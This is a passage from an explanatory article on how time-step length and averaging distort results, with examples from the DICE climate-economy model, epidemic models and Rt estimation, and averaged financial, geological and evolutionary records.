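Adaptive control can also fail when an equilibrium becomes unstable during a run. While the equilibrium is stable, deviations shrink to almost nothing and the program lengthens its steps. Suppose the reactor's cooling then weakens, so that small deviations start to grow. With ten-minute steps, backward Euler amplifies deviations only while the growth rate is between 0 and 0.2 per minute. If the rate passes through that range within a step or two, the computed deviation hardly grows, and above 0.2 the method damps it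 again. The estimated error stays small, so the program does not shorten the step.

A solver can also step over an instability in the van der Pol oscillator. Between −1 and 1 there is a slow path along which x could in principle drift for years, but the slightest deviation from it grows at a rate of up to 1,000 per day. If x starts at 0.1, a deviation of one millionth throws it off the path within about twenty minutes. Backward Euler with one-day steps multiplies that deviation by about −0.001 each day, so the computed x stays on the path for almost five years before it jumps. An adaptive program would detect the growth and follow it if its first step were shorter than about three minutes. If the first step is a day, the program estimates a tiny error and accepts the step.

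## What did ten-year steps do to climate-economy models?

DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, used ten-year time steps until its 2007 version. Its optimal carbon tax was about 50 percent too high, partly because of the step length.

The economist William Nordhaus published the first version of DICE in 1992 and shared the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics largely for this work. A working group of US federal agencies later used DICE as one of three models to put a price on carbon emissions. In the model, capital and labour produce the world's output, and output causes emissions. The carbon builds up in the air, warms the planet and passes slowly into the ocean. Warming reduces output, by about 2.5 percent at 3 degrees of warming in the 2007 version. A planner in the model chooses how much the world consumes in each period and what share of emissions it prevents,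 so as to maximise discounted welfare over 600 years. The social cost of carbon is the damage from one more ton of carbon, and the optimal carbon tax normally equals it.

### Warming from future emissions

Ten-year steps make modelled warming arrive too late. Under explicit Euler, carbon emitted from 2005 onwards first appears in the air in 2015 and first raises the temperature in 2025. But in detailed climate models, the warming from a pulse of carbon peaks after only about ten years.

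Nordhaus shortened the delay by changing the timing of the equations. His 2007 program calculated the temperature in 2025 from the average of the carbon in the air in 2025 and 2035. As Cai and colleagues point out, emissions between 2025 and 2035 therefore increased the warming between 2015 and 2025. This is physically impossible. It also complicates the planner's problem, because the model's current state no longer contains everything needed to calculate the next state.

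The climate equations used an implicit rule and the economic equations an explicit one, a mixture that Cai and colleagues say has no mathematical foundation. The equation for capital shows how an intuitive rule can go wrong. Capital K loses 10 percent of its value each year, and I is investment per year:

Kₙ₊₁ = 0.9¹⁰ · Kₙ + 10 · I

The first term is reasonable, since ten years of depreciation leave 35 percent of the old capital. The second term adds ten years of investment without depreciating any of it, although a machine bought in the first year should have lost more than half its value by the tenth. If investment is 1 trillion dollars a year, capital should settle at 10 trillion, where depreciation equals investment, but in this equation it settles at 15.4 trillion. Explicit Euler with the same ten-year step gives the correct 10 trillion, because capital then stops changing only where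 its true rate of change is zero.

The error compounds because Nordhaus's program fixed savings at 22 percent of output, so extra capital raises output and therefore investment. With constant population and technology and no climate damage, capital would end up 85 percent too high and output 20 percent too high. Higher output increases emissions and the dollar value of damages, so this equation probably explains part of the inflated tax.

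### The same model in steps of three months

Cai and colleagues wrote down the differential equations behind DICE-2007 and solved them with standard methods. They call the result DICE-CJL, after their initials. They replaced the decade-by-decade growth rule for productivity in Nordhaus's program with a formula that gives productivity at any date. They also let the planner choose the savings rate and gave the model a more realistic ending after 600 years. They adjusted five climate parameters so that, without climate policy, carbon and temperature followed the same paths as in DICE-2007.

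The 2007 program gave carbon taxes about 50 percent higher than the versions with short steps. In a letter to *Nature Climate Change*, *Open science is necessary* (2012), the same three economists plotted the taxes from steps of one year, six months and three months, which all fell on a single line. The gap between these taxes and those from the 2007 program remained whether or not they had adjusted the climate parameters. They could find the problem only because Nordhaus had published his code. They complained that consulting firms doing similar work for the US government did not have to disclose their formulas.

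To measure the errors, Cai and colleagues estimated the exact solution by Richardson extrapolation from runs with very short time steps. The table gives the approximate errors in capital, atmospheric carbon and temperature, and the running times on a single-processor Mac.

| Version | Time step | Running time | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-2007 | 10 years | – | 10% for carbon and temperature, larger for capital |
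| Explicit Euler | 2 years | 5.3 seconds | 1% |
| Explicit Euler | 1 year | 0.8 seconds | below 1% |
| Explicit Euler | 1 week | 29 minutes | 0.01% |
| Trapezoidal | 10 years | 0.9 seconds | 0.1 to 1% |
| Trapezoidal | 1 month | 6 minutes | 0.0001% |

The two-year Euler run took longer than the annual one because it started from scratch, while each run with a shorter step started from the solution for a longer step. The weekly run was about 2,000 times slower than the annual run but gave nearly the same results.

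The trapezoidal method with ten-year steps was about as accurate as explicit Euler with annual steps, and took about as long to run. Ten-year steps were therefore short enough for these equations if the modeller used a suitable method. Cai's later review attributes the 50 percent to the ten-year step, but the trapezoidal result shows that the way DICE-2007 calculated each step mattered at least as much. Cai and colleagues do not say how much of the gap came from each of the timing of the warming, the capital equation and their other changes.

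### Why later studies found almost no difference

Nordhaus moved to five-year steps in the 2013 version and kept them in 2016, but some of the odd timing remained. *DICE2013R-mc* (2016), a Matlab version of the model, has a footnote saying that it mixes forward and backward Euler rules inconsistently. Kellett, Weller and colleagues (2018), in *Feedback, Dynamics, and Optimal Control in Climate Economics*, explain that Nordhaus's code calculates the next temperature from the heat that carbon traps at the end of the step, as backward Euler would, but uses the constants of forward Euler. They corrected this and found a negligible effect on the results.

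Two studies compared five-year steps with annual ones. Belaia (2019), in *Optimal Climate Strategy with Mitigation, Carbon Removal, and Solar Geoengineering*, needed an annual step to represent solar geoengineering, which cools the Earth quickly by reflecting sunlight. She matched the paths of outside inputs such as population, recalibrated the carbon cycle, and found only a small difference in emission cuts in the early years. Fries and Quante (2023), in *Intergenerational Equitable Climate Change Mitigation*, rewrote DICE-2016 as an Euler scheme with an adjustable step and called the differences between one-year and five-year steps negligible for their study.

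These findings are compatible with the 50 percent gap because they start from a five-year step, where the errors are smaller. In its five-year form, the capital equation turns an investment of 1 trillion dollars a year into 12.2 trillion of capital, 22 percent too much instead of 54 percent. The forward-looking temperature rule also reaches less far ahead than it did in 2007.

Matching the inputs and recalibrating the carbon cycle remove further differences. Productivity in DICE-2007 grows by about 10 percent per ten-year step at first. A modeller who shortened the step to a year without converting this figure would get about 10 percent growth a year, and the carbon tax would be very different because of the wrong input, not because of numerical accuracy. Recalibration can also hide a numerical error, as it did in the river models.

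The size of a gap between results also depends on which output is compared. In Belaia's version of DICE, the cost of preventing one more ton of carbon rises with the 1.8 power of the share of emissions prevented. A tax that is 50 percent higher therefore corresponds to emission cuts only 25 percent higher, so the same gap looks smaller in emission cuts than in taxes.

Another explanation is that the climate in DICE-2016 responds so slowly that a five-year step misses little. Its coefficients give the air and upper ocean a decay time of nearly 40 years. If the deep ocean stays unchanged, one five-year Euler step reduces excess warmth to 87.2 percent of its starting value, and five annual steps reduce it to 87.8 percent. This explanation is less reassuring because Folini, Kübler and colleagues (2022), in *The climate in climate economics*, found that DICE-2016 responds much more slowly than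 detailed climate models do.

### Recalibrated versions with an adjustable step

In DICE-2016, the five-year step is built into the coefficients. For example, 12 percent of the carbon in the air passes into the upper ocean per step. If a modeller ran these equations once a year without changing the coefficients, carbon would leave the air five times too fast. In their version, CDICE ("calibrated DICE"), Folini and colleagues express every coefficient per year and multiply it by the length of the step, so users can choose the step.

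They set its parameters with two experiments that climate scientists commonly run on their own models. One adds 100 billion tons of carbon to the air at once and tracks how much remains there. The other suddenly quadruples the carbon dioxide in the air and tracks the temperature. They then checked the result against a gradual rise in carbon dioxide and against standard scenarios of past and future emissions.

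In DICE-2016, too much carbon stayed in the air and the temperature responded too slowly to it. Without climate policy, these two faults partly cancelled and the warming looked plausible, but under the optimal policy they did not, and the warming fell outside the range of the climate models. Recalibrating to the average of those models gave a similar social cost of carbon, but long-term warming was about one degree lower and the result depended much less on the discount rate. Calibrating to different climate models, all plausible, changed the social cost of carbon by up to a factor of four, far more than the 50 percent error in the 2007 version.

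The length of the time step also matters more when the modelled climate responds faster. Suppose the air and upper ocean have a decay time of four years, which is about the average in detailed climate models. Five annual explicit Euler steps reduce an excess of temperature to 24 percent of its initial value, close to the exact 29 percent. A single five-year step turns it into a deficit of 25 percent. A ten-year step multiplies it by −1.5, so the temperature would swing more widely with each step. A modeller who corrects the climate equations but keeps the old step and the explicit method could therefore introduce an error that was absent when the modelled climate responded slowly.

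Modellers have not settled on one step since then. *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (2023) combines DICE-2016 with a newer simple climate model and shortens the step to three years, which gives the planner more freedom to change course in the near term. According to Cai, the 2023 version of DICE, which Nordhaus and Lint Barrage published in 2024, also replaced the old climate equations with ones that track four stores of carbon and two temperatures. *Building Interpretable Climate Emulators for Economics* (2024) sets out a general procedure for fitting simple carbon cycles to climate models, including extreme ones. In *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), Scheidegger teaches graduate students a form of CDICE that accepts steps of one, five or ten years. *Scenario-based actuarial climate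 risk assessment via calibration of the DICE model* (2025) still starts from DICE-2016 with its five-year steps.

### Adding recessions and tipping points

All these versions of DICE are deterministic, and the planner knows the whole future in advance. They include no recessions, and damage depends only on the current temperature, so it would disappear if the planet cooled.

In *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015) added two kinds of random event to DICE-2007 to create DSICE, which advances in annual steps. In DSICE, productivity rises and falls unpredictably, and part of each change in its growth rate persists, so one bad year makes further bad years more likely. Cai and colleagues fitted these shocks to data on consumption per person and needed annual steps to represent them.

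The other addition is a tipping event, an irreversible shift such as the loss of an ice sheet. Each year, the probability that it does not begin is

exp(−λ · (T − T*))

where T is the air temperature, T* is the temperature below which tipping is impossible, and λ is the hazard rate per degree. Below T*, the probability of no tipping is 1. Unlike a fixed threshold, this formula never makes tipping certain at a particular temperature.

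Suppose λ is 0.005 per degree and the planet stays one degree above T*. The chance of tipping is then 0.5 percent a year and 4.9 percent over ten years. A ten-year version of the formula gives the same 4.9 percent, so tipping is possible with either step length, but annual steps let the planner respond within a year.

A tipping event starts suddenly, but its damage usually grows slowly. Cai and colleagues cite estimates of about ten years for the loss of Arctic summer sea ice and more than three hundred years for the Greenland ice sheet. In DSICE, the damage therefore passes through several stages of random length before it reaches its final level, which is also uncertain.

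These risks raised the social cost of carbon. For 2005, Nordhaus's version of DICE gave 35 dollars per ton of carbon. In the main DSICE case, economic shocks alone raised the figure to 61 dollars, 65 percent more than in the same model without them. Economic and tipping risks together raised it to 125 dollars, and other plausible assumptions about tipping gave as much as 354 dollars. The two effects were not additive, since the figure with both risks lay between the values that each risk gave alone. The old ten-year calculation had made the carbon tax too high, while leaving out random events had made it too low by a larger factor, so correcting only the step would have moved the tax further from the DSICE result.

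The future carbon price also becomes uncertain. With economic shocks alone, the social cost of carbon in 2100 has an expected value of 286 dollars per ton, a 10 percent chance of exceeding 700 dollars, and a 1 percent chance of exceeding 1,200. These figures depend on how strongly people are assumed to dislike risk. Across the preferences that Cai and colleagues considered plausible, the 2005 value with economic shocks alone ranged from 35 to 115 dollars.

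When the tipping event begins, the social cost of carbon drops at once, even though most of the damage is still to come. Part of the earlier value reflected the benefit of making tipping less likely, and emission cuts can no longer provide that benefit. The social cost of carbon can rise instead if one tipping event makes others more likely. Cai describes a later study with Timothy Lenton and Thomas Lontzek of five interacting events, including the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. Together, these risks multiplied the initial social cost of carbon by nearly eight.

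Random events make the model much harder to solve. Without them, the planner needs only one path for the next 600 years, and the annual version of that problem took less than a second to solve. In DSICE, the planner needs a decision for every combination of nine state variables that might occur. Cai and colleagues used a few million processor hours on the Blue Waters supercomputer to solve the model for hundreds of sets of assumptions.

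### Shocks within a year

Even in DSICE, the temperature is one global figure per year. The equations represent heat waves, floods and failed harvests only as part of the average damage at a given temperature or as an unexplained fall in productivity, and a weekly step would not add them as separate events. The model also lacks a power grid, which would need hourly detail to show a shortage.

Some of this missing detail affects the estimated damage. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, 2025) estimates how daily temperatures affect economic growth and combines the result with regional projections of daily temperatures through the year. Climate change warms some days of the year more than others. Accounting for this raised the estimate of global damages in 2050 by 25 percent, with a range of 21 to 28 percent across scenarios.

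In the November 2026 version of their paper, Fillon and colleagues found that the global difference disappears if the comparison uses the average warming of each month instead of each year. Yearly averages had hidden differences between seasons, while day-to-day variation added little to the global total. Twelve monthly temperatures would therefore be enough to estimate total global damage, but they would be of little use for estimating damage in a single region during the week of a heat wave.

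## What do daily and weekly steps miss in an epidemic?

Epidemic models usually advance by a day or a week. These steps are short compared with the years-long steps of climate-economy models, but an outbreak can grow eightfold in a week. With explicit time-stepping, daily steps clearly underestimate such growth and weekly steps miss most of it, because people infected during one step infect nobody until the next.

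The standard SIR model divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered, who are immune:

dS/dt = −β · S · I/N

dI/dt = β · S · I/N − γ · I

In the SIR model, β is the number of people that one infected person infects per day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and γ is the recovery rate, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. *Estimation in emerging epidemics* (Britton and Scalia Tomba, 2018) shows that at the start of an SIR epidemic, the basic reproduction number R₀, the average number of people that each case infects, is β/γ, and the number of cases grows at the rate β − γ. In the related SIS model, recovery brings no immunity, so people become susceptible again.

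Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0.2 per day. An infection then lasts five days, R₀ is 2.5, and cases grow continuously at 30 percent a day. The table compares the factor by which cases multiply under continuous growth with the factor that explicit Euler steps give.

| Method | After 1 week | After 2 weeks | After 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 8.2 | 67 | 4,447 |
| Daily Euler steps | 6.3 | 39 | 1,550 |
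| Weekly Euler steps | 3.1 | 9.6 | 92 |

The daily error depends on what "30 percent a day" means. If case reports show each day's figure 30 percent above the last, then multiplying by 1.3 every day is correct. The matching continuous rate is ln 1.3, or about 26 percent a day, so a modeller who puts 30 percent into the differential equation overestimates the growth.

### From rates to probabilities

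A model that follows individual people needs the probability that an infected person recovers during a step of length h. The obvious choice is γ · h, but for a weekly step this gives 1.4, which is not a probability. The recovery rate applies only to people who are still infected, and their number falls during the week. If the modeller cuts the step into n short pieces, the chance of staying infected through all of them is (1 − γh/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−γh) as the pieces get shorter. The probability of recovery is therefore

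1 − exp(−γ · h)

This gives 75 percent for a week and 18 percent for a day, where the simple product gives 20.

In *The limitations of discrete-time approaches to continuous-time contagion dynamics*, Fennell, Melnik and Gleeson (2016) calculated the error from using the rate multiplied by the time step as a probability. The error is below 0.01 when this product is below 0.1, about 0.1 when it is 0.5, and 0.37 when it is 1.

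In models of whole populations, the same shortcut can produce a negative number of patients. *Numerical Methods in the Context of Compartmental Models in Epidemiology* (Kratz, Pardoux and Samegni Kepgnou, 2018) gives an example using the SIS model with explicit steps, where β · h is 1 and γ · h is 2. With weekly steps, a γ · h of 2 corresponds to a disease that lasts three and a half days. If 10 percent of the population is infected this week, the result for next week is −1 percent.

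Converting each rate separately is not enough when two events compete. Suppose infected people recover at a rate of 0.2 per day and go to hospital at 0.1 per day. Over a week, the formula gives 75 percent for recovery and 50 percent for hospital, which add up to more than 100. A program that draws the two events independently will assign both to many patients, so it needs a rule for which came first. If it always checks recovery first, only 12 percent go to hospital in the first week.

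The correct method adds the rates before converting them to probabilities. The chance that either event happens within a week is 1 − exp(−0.3 · 7), or 88 percent. Dividing this in proportion to the two rates gives 59 percent who recover and 29 percent who go to hospital. With the recovery-first program, 14 percent of all patients would eventually reach hospital instead of a third. Daily steps make the error much smaller, with 30 percent reaching hospital instead of 33.

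A weekly step underestimates growth even when the recovery probability is correct. In the SIR example, it multiplies cases by 3.7, less than half the correct factor of 8.2, because the program calculates new infections as if the number of infectious people stayed fixed all week.

### When everyone changes at once

Someone who catches a disease on Monday may pass it on by Thursday, and someone who recovers on Tuesday infects nobody on Wednesday. A program with fixed steps usually updates everyone at the same time, using the state of the population at the start of the step.

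Fennell and colleagues isolated the effect of simultaneous updating in an SIS model of ten people, all in contact with one another, with infection and recovery rates both equal to 1. With a step of 0.1, the error in each probability is below 0.005, yet the results still differed visibly from the exact solution, which left simultaneous updating as the cause. With a step of 1, every infected person recovers and every susceptible person catches the disease at each step, so the outbreak alternates between one patient and nine. All simulations with that step ended with exactly nine people infected at time 3.

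This bias had already affected a published comparison. In 2008, Chakrabarti and colleagues proposed a discrete-time theory of how infections spread through networks. They compared it and two older continuous-time theories with simulations that used a time step of 1, and their own theory came closest. Fennell and colleagues repeated one of the tests with continuous-time simulations, on a random network of 1,000 people with an average of four contacts each. About 4 percent of people remained infected, and one of the older theories came closer to this figure than the new one. When the recovery rate was a third as high, the two kinds of simulation hardly differed.

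### Thresholds that depend on the step

An epidemic threshold separates diseases that die out from diseases that persist, so a shift in the threshold can reverse a forecast. On a similar network of 10,000 people, the theoretical threshold is an infection rate of 0.25 times the recovery rate. Fennell and colleagues found this value in simulations where a tenth of infected people recovered in each step. When all of them recovered in each step, the threshold fell to 0.20. With these longer steps, diseases with an infection rate between 0.20 and 0.25 times the recovery rate could therefore persist in the simulation when they should have died out.

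The estimated reproduction number, R₀, can also change with the length of the time step. Gourieroux and Jasiak (2020), in *Analysis of Virus Propagation*, explain why for the SIS model. In continuous time, switching from days to weeks multiplies both β and γ by seven, so R₀ = β/γ stays the same. In discrete time, two daily steps do not combine into one longer step of the same form, because the result contains fourth powers of the number infected. An equation that fits daily data is therefore wrong for weekly data, and daily and weekly data give different values of R₀.

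Suppose a modeller of the epidemic with a true R₀ of 2.5 uses the correct recovery probability and adjusts the infection parameter until the discrete model reproduces the early growth. With daily steps, the ratio of the infection parameter to the recovery probability is 2.9. With weekly steps it is 10.5, because an eightfold rise has to come from a single round of infection.

In *Bifurcations in the Herd Immunity Threshold for Discrete-Time Models of Epidemic Spread*, Ozbay, Nielsen and Nguyen (2023) found that the herd immunity threshold jumped up and down as they raised the chance of infection in discrete simulations. The threshold is the share of the population that has to be immune before an epidemic starts to shrink. In the continuous SIR model it is 1 − 1/R₀, which rises smoothly as a disease becomes more infectious. In the simulations, they measured it as the share of people who had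 caught the disease by the time the number of infected people peaked. In one set of runs, with 1,000 people who all recovered after one step, the threshold could be either 0.6 or 1 at identical settings.

The jumps arise because the peak has to fall on a whole step. Two runs with almost the same curve may peak at steps 5 and 6, and the second includes an extra step's worth of infections. Larger populations made the jumps sharper and more numerous, and equations without randomness produced them too, so chance is not the cause. The epidemics themselves barely differed, and the jumps come largely from estimating the threshold from the date of the peak. A shorter step should shrink them because fewer people catch the disease in each one.

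### Simulating one event at a time

The Gillespie algorithm avoids a fixed time step by moving from one event to the next. For example, it can simulate an SIR epidemic in a village of 100 people, with 10 infected, 90 susceptible and the same rates as before.

1. Add up the rates of all possible events. New infections occur at 0.5 · 90 · 10/100 = 4.5 per day and recoveries at 0.2 · 10 = 2 per day, which makes 6.5 events per day.
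2. Draw the waiting time until the next event. The program picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates −ln(u)/6.5. If u is 0.4, the wait is 0.14 days, or 3.4 hours.
3. Draw the type of event in proportion to the rates. It is an infection with a probability of 4.5/6.5, or 69 percent, and otherwise a recovery.
4. Move the clock forward, change that one person's state and recalculate the rates. After a recovery, nine people are infected and the total falls to 5.85 per day, so the average wait grows from 3.7 to 4.1 hours.

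The algorithm reproduces the continuous-time model exactly, apart from random variation between runs. It uses rates without converting them, prevents competing events from both happening, and updates the rates immediately after each new infection.

The Gillespie algorithm can also be faster than fixed steps. For the network of 1,000 people, Fennell and colleagues needed 42 seconds with the algorithm and 43 minutes with fixed steps of 0.01. Even steps of 1 took 81 seconds, since the program has to check every person at every step. The advantage disappears in large populations. An epidemic that infects 600,000 people involves 1.2 million infections and recoveries, each with its own step, so Kratz and colleagues switched to tau-leaping, which handles many events together.

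### Reproduction numbers from weekly counts

During an outbreak, health agencies track the time-varying reproduction number, Rₜ, the average number of people whom a case infects under current conditions. A widely used program, EpiEstim, estimates it from this relation:

expected cases today = Rₜ · (w₁ · cases yesterday + w₂ · cases two days ago + …)

The weights w describe the serial interval, the time between a patient's first symptoms and those of someone they infect. It is used in place of the generation time, which is harder to observe. For influenza, the mean serial interval is about two to four days.

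Many agencies publish only weekly counts. If a modeller runs the same formula in weekly steps, it assumes that a patient and the person who infected them never appear in the same week, though for influenza they usually do. Suppose each infection leads to the next after exactly three and a half days and Rₜ is 1.5. Two generations fit into a week, so the weekly count grows by a factor of 2.25, and a method that allows one generation per week gives an Rₜ of about 2.25. The agency would think it had to prevent 56 percent of infections to stop the growth, when 33 percent would be enough. In a shrinking epidemic, the method underestimates Rₜ instead, so a true value of 0.75 looks like 0.56.

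*Estimating the epidemic reproduction number from temporally aggregated incidence data* (Nash, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) extends EpiEstim to reconstruct daily cases from weekly counts. The program first spreads each week's cases evenly over seven days and estimates one reproduction number per week. It then converts each number into a growth rate, redistributes that week's cases along a curve with that growth rate while keeping the weekly total, and repeats the cycle, ten times by default.

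The reconstruction was tested on daily records that had been added up into weeks. Over a sliding seven-day window, estimates from the reconstructed data explained 98 percent of the variation in estimates from the original daily data for British COVID-19 cases, and 91 percent for influenza in the American military. Estimates for single days agreed far less, at 67 and 13 percent. The lower agreement may not be a fault of the reconstruction, because office hours made the daily records dip at weekends and peak on Mondays. In simulated outbreaks with such a pattern, the reconstructed data gave more accurate results than the daily reports.

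Because of averaging loss, the method cannot recover a change within a week, whatever time step it uses. If a lockdown starts on a Thursday and the reporting week starts on a Monday, the estimated fall in transmission is gradual and seems to begin on the Monday, before the lockdown.

Another approach simulates the epidemic in daily steps with many trial values of Rₜ and keeps the runs that match the weekly count. Ogi-Gittins, Steyn and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based inference of the time-dependent reproduction number*, added random under-reporting to this method and tested it on 1,000 simulated outbreaks, each with nine reporting rates. The average error was 26 percent, compared with 31 percent for the formula in weekly steps. The uncertainty estimates improved much more, with 95 percent intervals that contained the true value 94 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for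 the weekly formula. Part of that gain came from accounting for unreported cases, since the earlier version, which ignored them, reached 75 percent. These tests used the serial interval of Ebola, about 15 days, so they probably understate the error that weekly steps cause for influenza, which has a shorter serial interval.

For data with strong weekend effects, the same group recommends using weekly totals instead of daily counts. Ogi-Gittins, Steyn and colleagues (2026), in *Robust estimation of the time-dependent reproduction number*, simulated influenza outbreaks in which offices reported some weekend cases only on Monday. They totalled the cases from Wednesday to Tuesday, so that each weekend and the following Monday fell in the same week, and then simulated in daily steps. In one example, with half of the weekend cases reported late, all 11 weekly intervals contained the true value,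 compared with 5 of 11 from the daily reports. Without any delays, the weekly totals did only slightly worse. However, transmission in these simulations never changed in the middle of a week, so they did not test the main drawback of weekly data, which is that it can hide such changes.

Weekly data have become more common since the pandemic. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) notes that a US hospital admissions programme stopped daily reporting in May 2024. The paper's method keeps daily steps in the model and compares only the weekly sums with the data. Simpler workarounds are still in use. *Influenza A/H3N2 epidemiology in England during the 2025 to 2026 season* describes one that divides weekly counts evenly among the days, smooths them with a 14-day average and estimates Rₜ over 14-day windows. This keeps the 3.6-day serial interval in the calculation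 but spreads any sudden change in transmission over several weeks.

### The case for discrete models

Some modellers prefer discrete time. Gourieroux and Jasiak recommend directly specifying each person's probability of moving between states from one day to the next. Such a model has no discretization error, because it doesn't approximate a differential equation, and it fits naturally with counts of people. Ozbay and colleagues add that human contacts cluster at certain times of day, whereas the usual continuous models spread them evenly.

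The most common argument for daily or weekly steps is that health agencies report cases at those intervals. Bâldea (2020), in *Quantifying Inaccuracies in Modeling COVID-19 Pandemic within a Continuous Time Picture*, therefore treats the daily version of a logistic epidemic as exact and the continuous one as the approximation. If both versions have the same growth rate and the outbreak starts at 1/1,500 of its final size, the continuous curve peaks about 2.65 days earlier, at practically the same height. If the outbreak starts at one millionth of its final size, the gap is about six days, because the curves have longer to diverge.

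The reporting schedule is a weak reason to call the daily curve exact, because infections also happen between reports. Most of the gap between the versions disappears if the modeller fits each one to the same early case counts instead of giving both the same growth rate. The bunching of contacts is a better reason for a discrete step, because it affects how the disease spreads. It supports a step of a day or less, but not a weekly step for a disease that passes through two generations in a week.

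## Why do averaged records make fast changes look slow?

A mean spreads a short event over the whole interval it covers, so a deep drop that lasts for minutes appears in a daily mean as a slight dip that lasts all day. Similarly, in rocks, fossils and climate records, the longer the interval between two measurements, the slower the change between them tends to look.

### A 20-minute dip in a daily mean

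Take a share price that stands at 100 all day, except for d minutes when it stands D percent lower. Taking the mean over an interval of Δ minutes divides the area of the dip, D · d, by the length of the interval. The mean is therefore lower by

D · d/Δ

Suppose the price suddenly drops 9 percent, roughly the depth of the American flash crash of 2010, and stays there for 20 minutes before recovering. A trading day has 390 minutes, so the daily mean falls by 9 · 20/390, or 0.46 percent. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so the quarterly mean falls by about 0.007 percent. If the price instead falls and recovers in straight lines over the same 20 minutes, both figures halve.

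A drop's effect on the daily mean depends only on its depth multiplied by its duration. A price that briefly falls by more than 5 percent can therefore have the same daily mean as one that stays 0.46 percent lower all day. If an investor's lender sells the shares as soon as they lose 5 percent, only the brief, deeper drop triggers the sale.

Many records keep the last value of each period, such as the closing price, instead of a mean. If the dip ends before the close, the closing price does not show it. A reading taken at a random moment each day has a 5 percent chance of landing in the dip, and one taken each quarter has about a 1 in 1,200 chance. A reading that lands there shows the full 9 percent drop, but a reader can't tell from it whether the drop lasted 20 minutes or several weeks. Storing the lowest and highest value of each period would preserve the depth of the dip but not its duration.

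### Sampling and aliasing

Occasional readings can also make a fast cycle look like a slow one that does not exist, an effect engineers call aliasing. On many coasts, high tide comes every 12 hours and 25 minutes, so the tides run about 50 minutes later each day. Someone who reads the water level only at noon therefore sees the tide about 50 minutes earlier in its cycle each day. After 15 days the readings have covered one whole cycle, and the chart shows a smooth wave 15 days long.

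Frequent enough readings prevent the false wave. By the sampling theorem, more than two readings per cycle of a signal's highest frequency are enough to reconstruct the signal exactly. For the tide, that means a reading at least every six hours or so. Daily means would also prevent most of the false wave, but they would hide the tide itself, because the highs and lows within a day nearly cancel and leave about 3 percent of the tide's height.

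The theorem is less useful for a single sudden event. A drop with sharp edges contains components of every frequency, so no fixed interval meets the condition. Readings every 15 minutes would include at least one during the 20-minute dip, but they could not show exactly when it began or ended.

### Sediment that arrives in bursts

Geologists noticed decades ago that the rate they measure depends on the length of the interval. *Time Not Our Time* (Paola, Ganti and colleagues, 2018) describes a mountainside of sandstone in Scotland, about 300 metres thick, that spans some 25 million years. It contains at most a few thousand beds, each of which formed within minutes or hours. If 3,000 beds took three hours each, the rock records about one year of deposition. Averaged over the 25 million years, the sand built up by about a hundredth of a millimetre a year. A ten-centimetre bed that formed in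 an hour built up some 70 million times faster.

The geologist Peter Sadler showed in *Sediment accumulation rates and the completeness of stratigraphic sections* (1981) that the pattern is general. He compiled nearly 25,000 rates, which ranged over at least eleven powers of ten, and found that the mean rate fell steadily as the time span grew. This happened mainly because sediment arrives in bursts separated by long pauses, though compaction and measurement error also contributed. In the river deposits that Paola and colleagues plot, a span ten times longer gives about a quarter of the rate.

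If pauses had a typical length, the measured rate would level off once the span covered many of them. Schumer and Jerolmack (2009), in *Real and apparent changes in sediment deposition rates through time*, show that the rate keeps falling if the chance of a pause longer than t falls only as t^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1. The mean length of a pause is then infinite, and the longer the span, the longer its longest pause is likely to be. The rate measured over a span T falls as T^(γ−1), even though sediment always builds up at the same speed between pauses. In nature pauses cannot be infinitely long, so the rate does eventually level off.

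Sediment seems to have accumulated much faster in the last 5 million years than before, and some researchers attributed the increase to a more variable climate that wore down mountains. Schumer and Jerolmack point out that the recent rates were measured over shorter spans than the older ones, so a process that never changed could produce the same apparent increase. Settling the question would require comparing rates over equal intervals.

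The effect is limited to records from single places. Sadler and Jerolmack later found that global rates do not depend on the time span when averaged over a large enough area, presumably because sediment is always settling somewhere.

### Evolution, and the trouble with dividing by time

Biologists measure rates of evolution in darwins. One darwin is a change in a trait, such as tooth length, by a factor of e (about 2.7) per million years. In 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich compared more than 500 such rates. *29+ Evidences for Macroevolution* (Theobald, 1999) gives his averages as 0.6 darwins for fossils, 370 for animals that had colonised new places in historical times, and 60,000 for laboratory experiments. Experiments last years, while fossil sequences can span millions of years.

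In *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, Gingerich (2001) used simulations to show that how the rate falls as the interval grows depends on the kind of change. The exponent in the table is the slope of the rate against the interval when both are on logarithmic scales.

| Kind of change | Net change over an interval 100 times longer | Measured rate | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
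| Steady trend | 100 times as large | The same | 0 |
| Random steps up and down | About 10 times as large | About a tenth | −0.5 |
| Fluctuation around a fixed level | The same | A hundredth | −1 |

He then checked this on an older mouse experiment that ran for 23 generations. Lines bred for large or small size gave exponents of −0.24 and −0.15, close to a steady trend. Lines without selection gave −0.84, close to fluctuation. According to *Three modes of evolution?* (2024), fossil sequences also have an exponent of about −1, so evolutionary changes are as large over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand.

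But measurement error can produce the same exponent. A 1 percent error in an animal's length looks like a change of 1 percent a year if the measurements are a year apart, and 0.001 percent a year if they are a thousand years apart. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, tested how much of the pattern could arise this way. They kept the time intervals of published data sets and reassigned the amounts of change at random. In the largest set, with 5,886 observations, a curve fitted to the real data explained 86.9 percent of the variation in rates, and curves fitted to the shuffled data explained 85.6 percent on average. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, argue that dividing a change by time and then plotting the result against time almost inevitably produces a falling rate. They recommend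 plotting the change itself.

If a trait really moves back and forth, rates measured over long intervals understate how fast it can change, but if the short-term changes are mostly error, rates measured over short intervals exaggerate it. The measured rate falls as the interval lengthens in both cases, so we need an independent estimate of the error to tell which explanation is right.

### Is the present warming without precedent?

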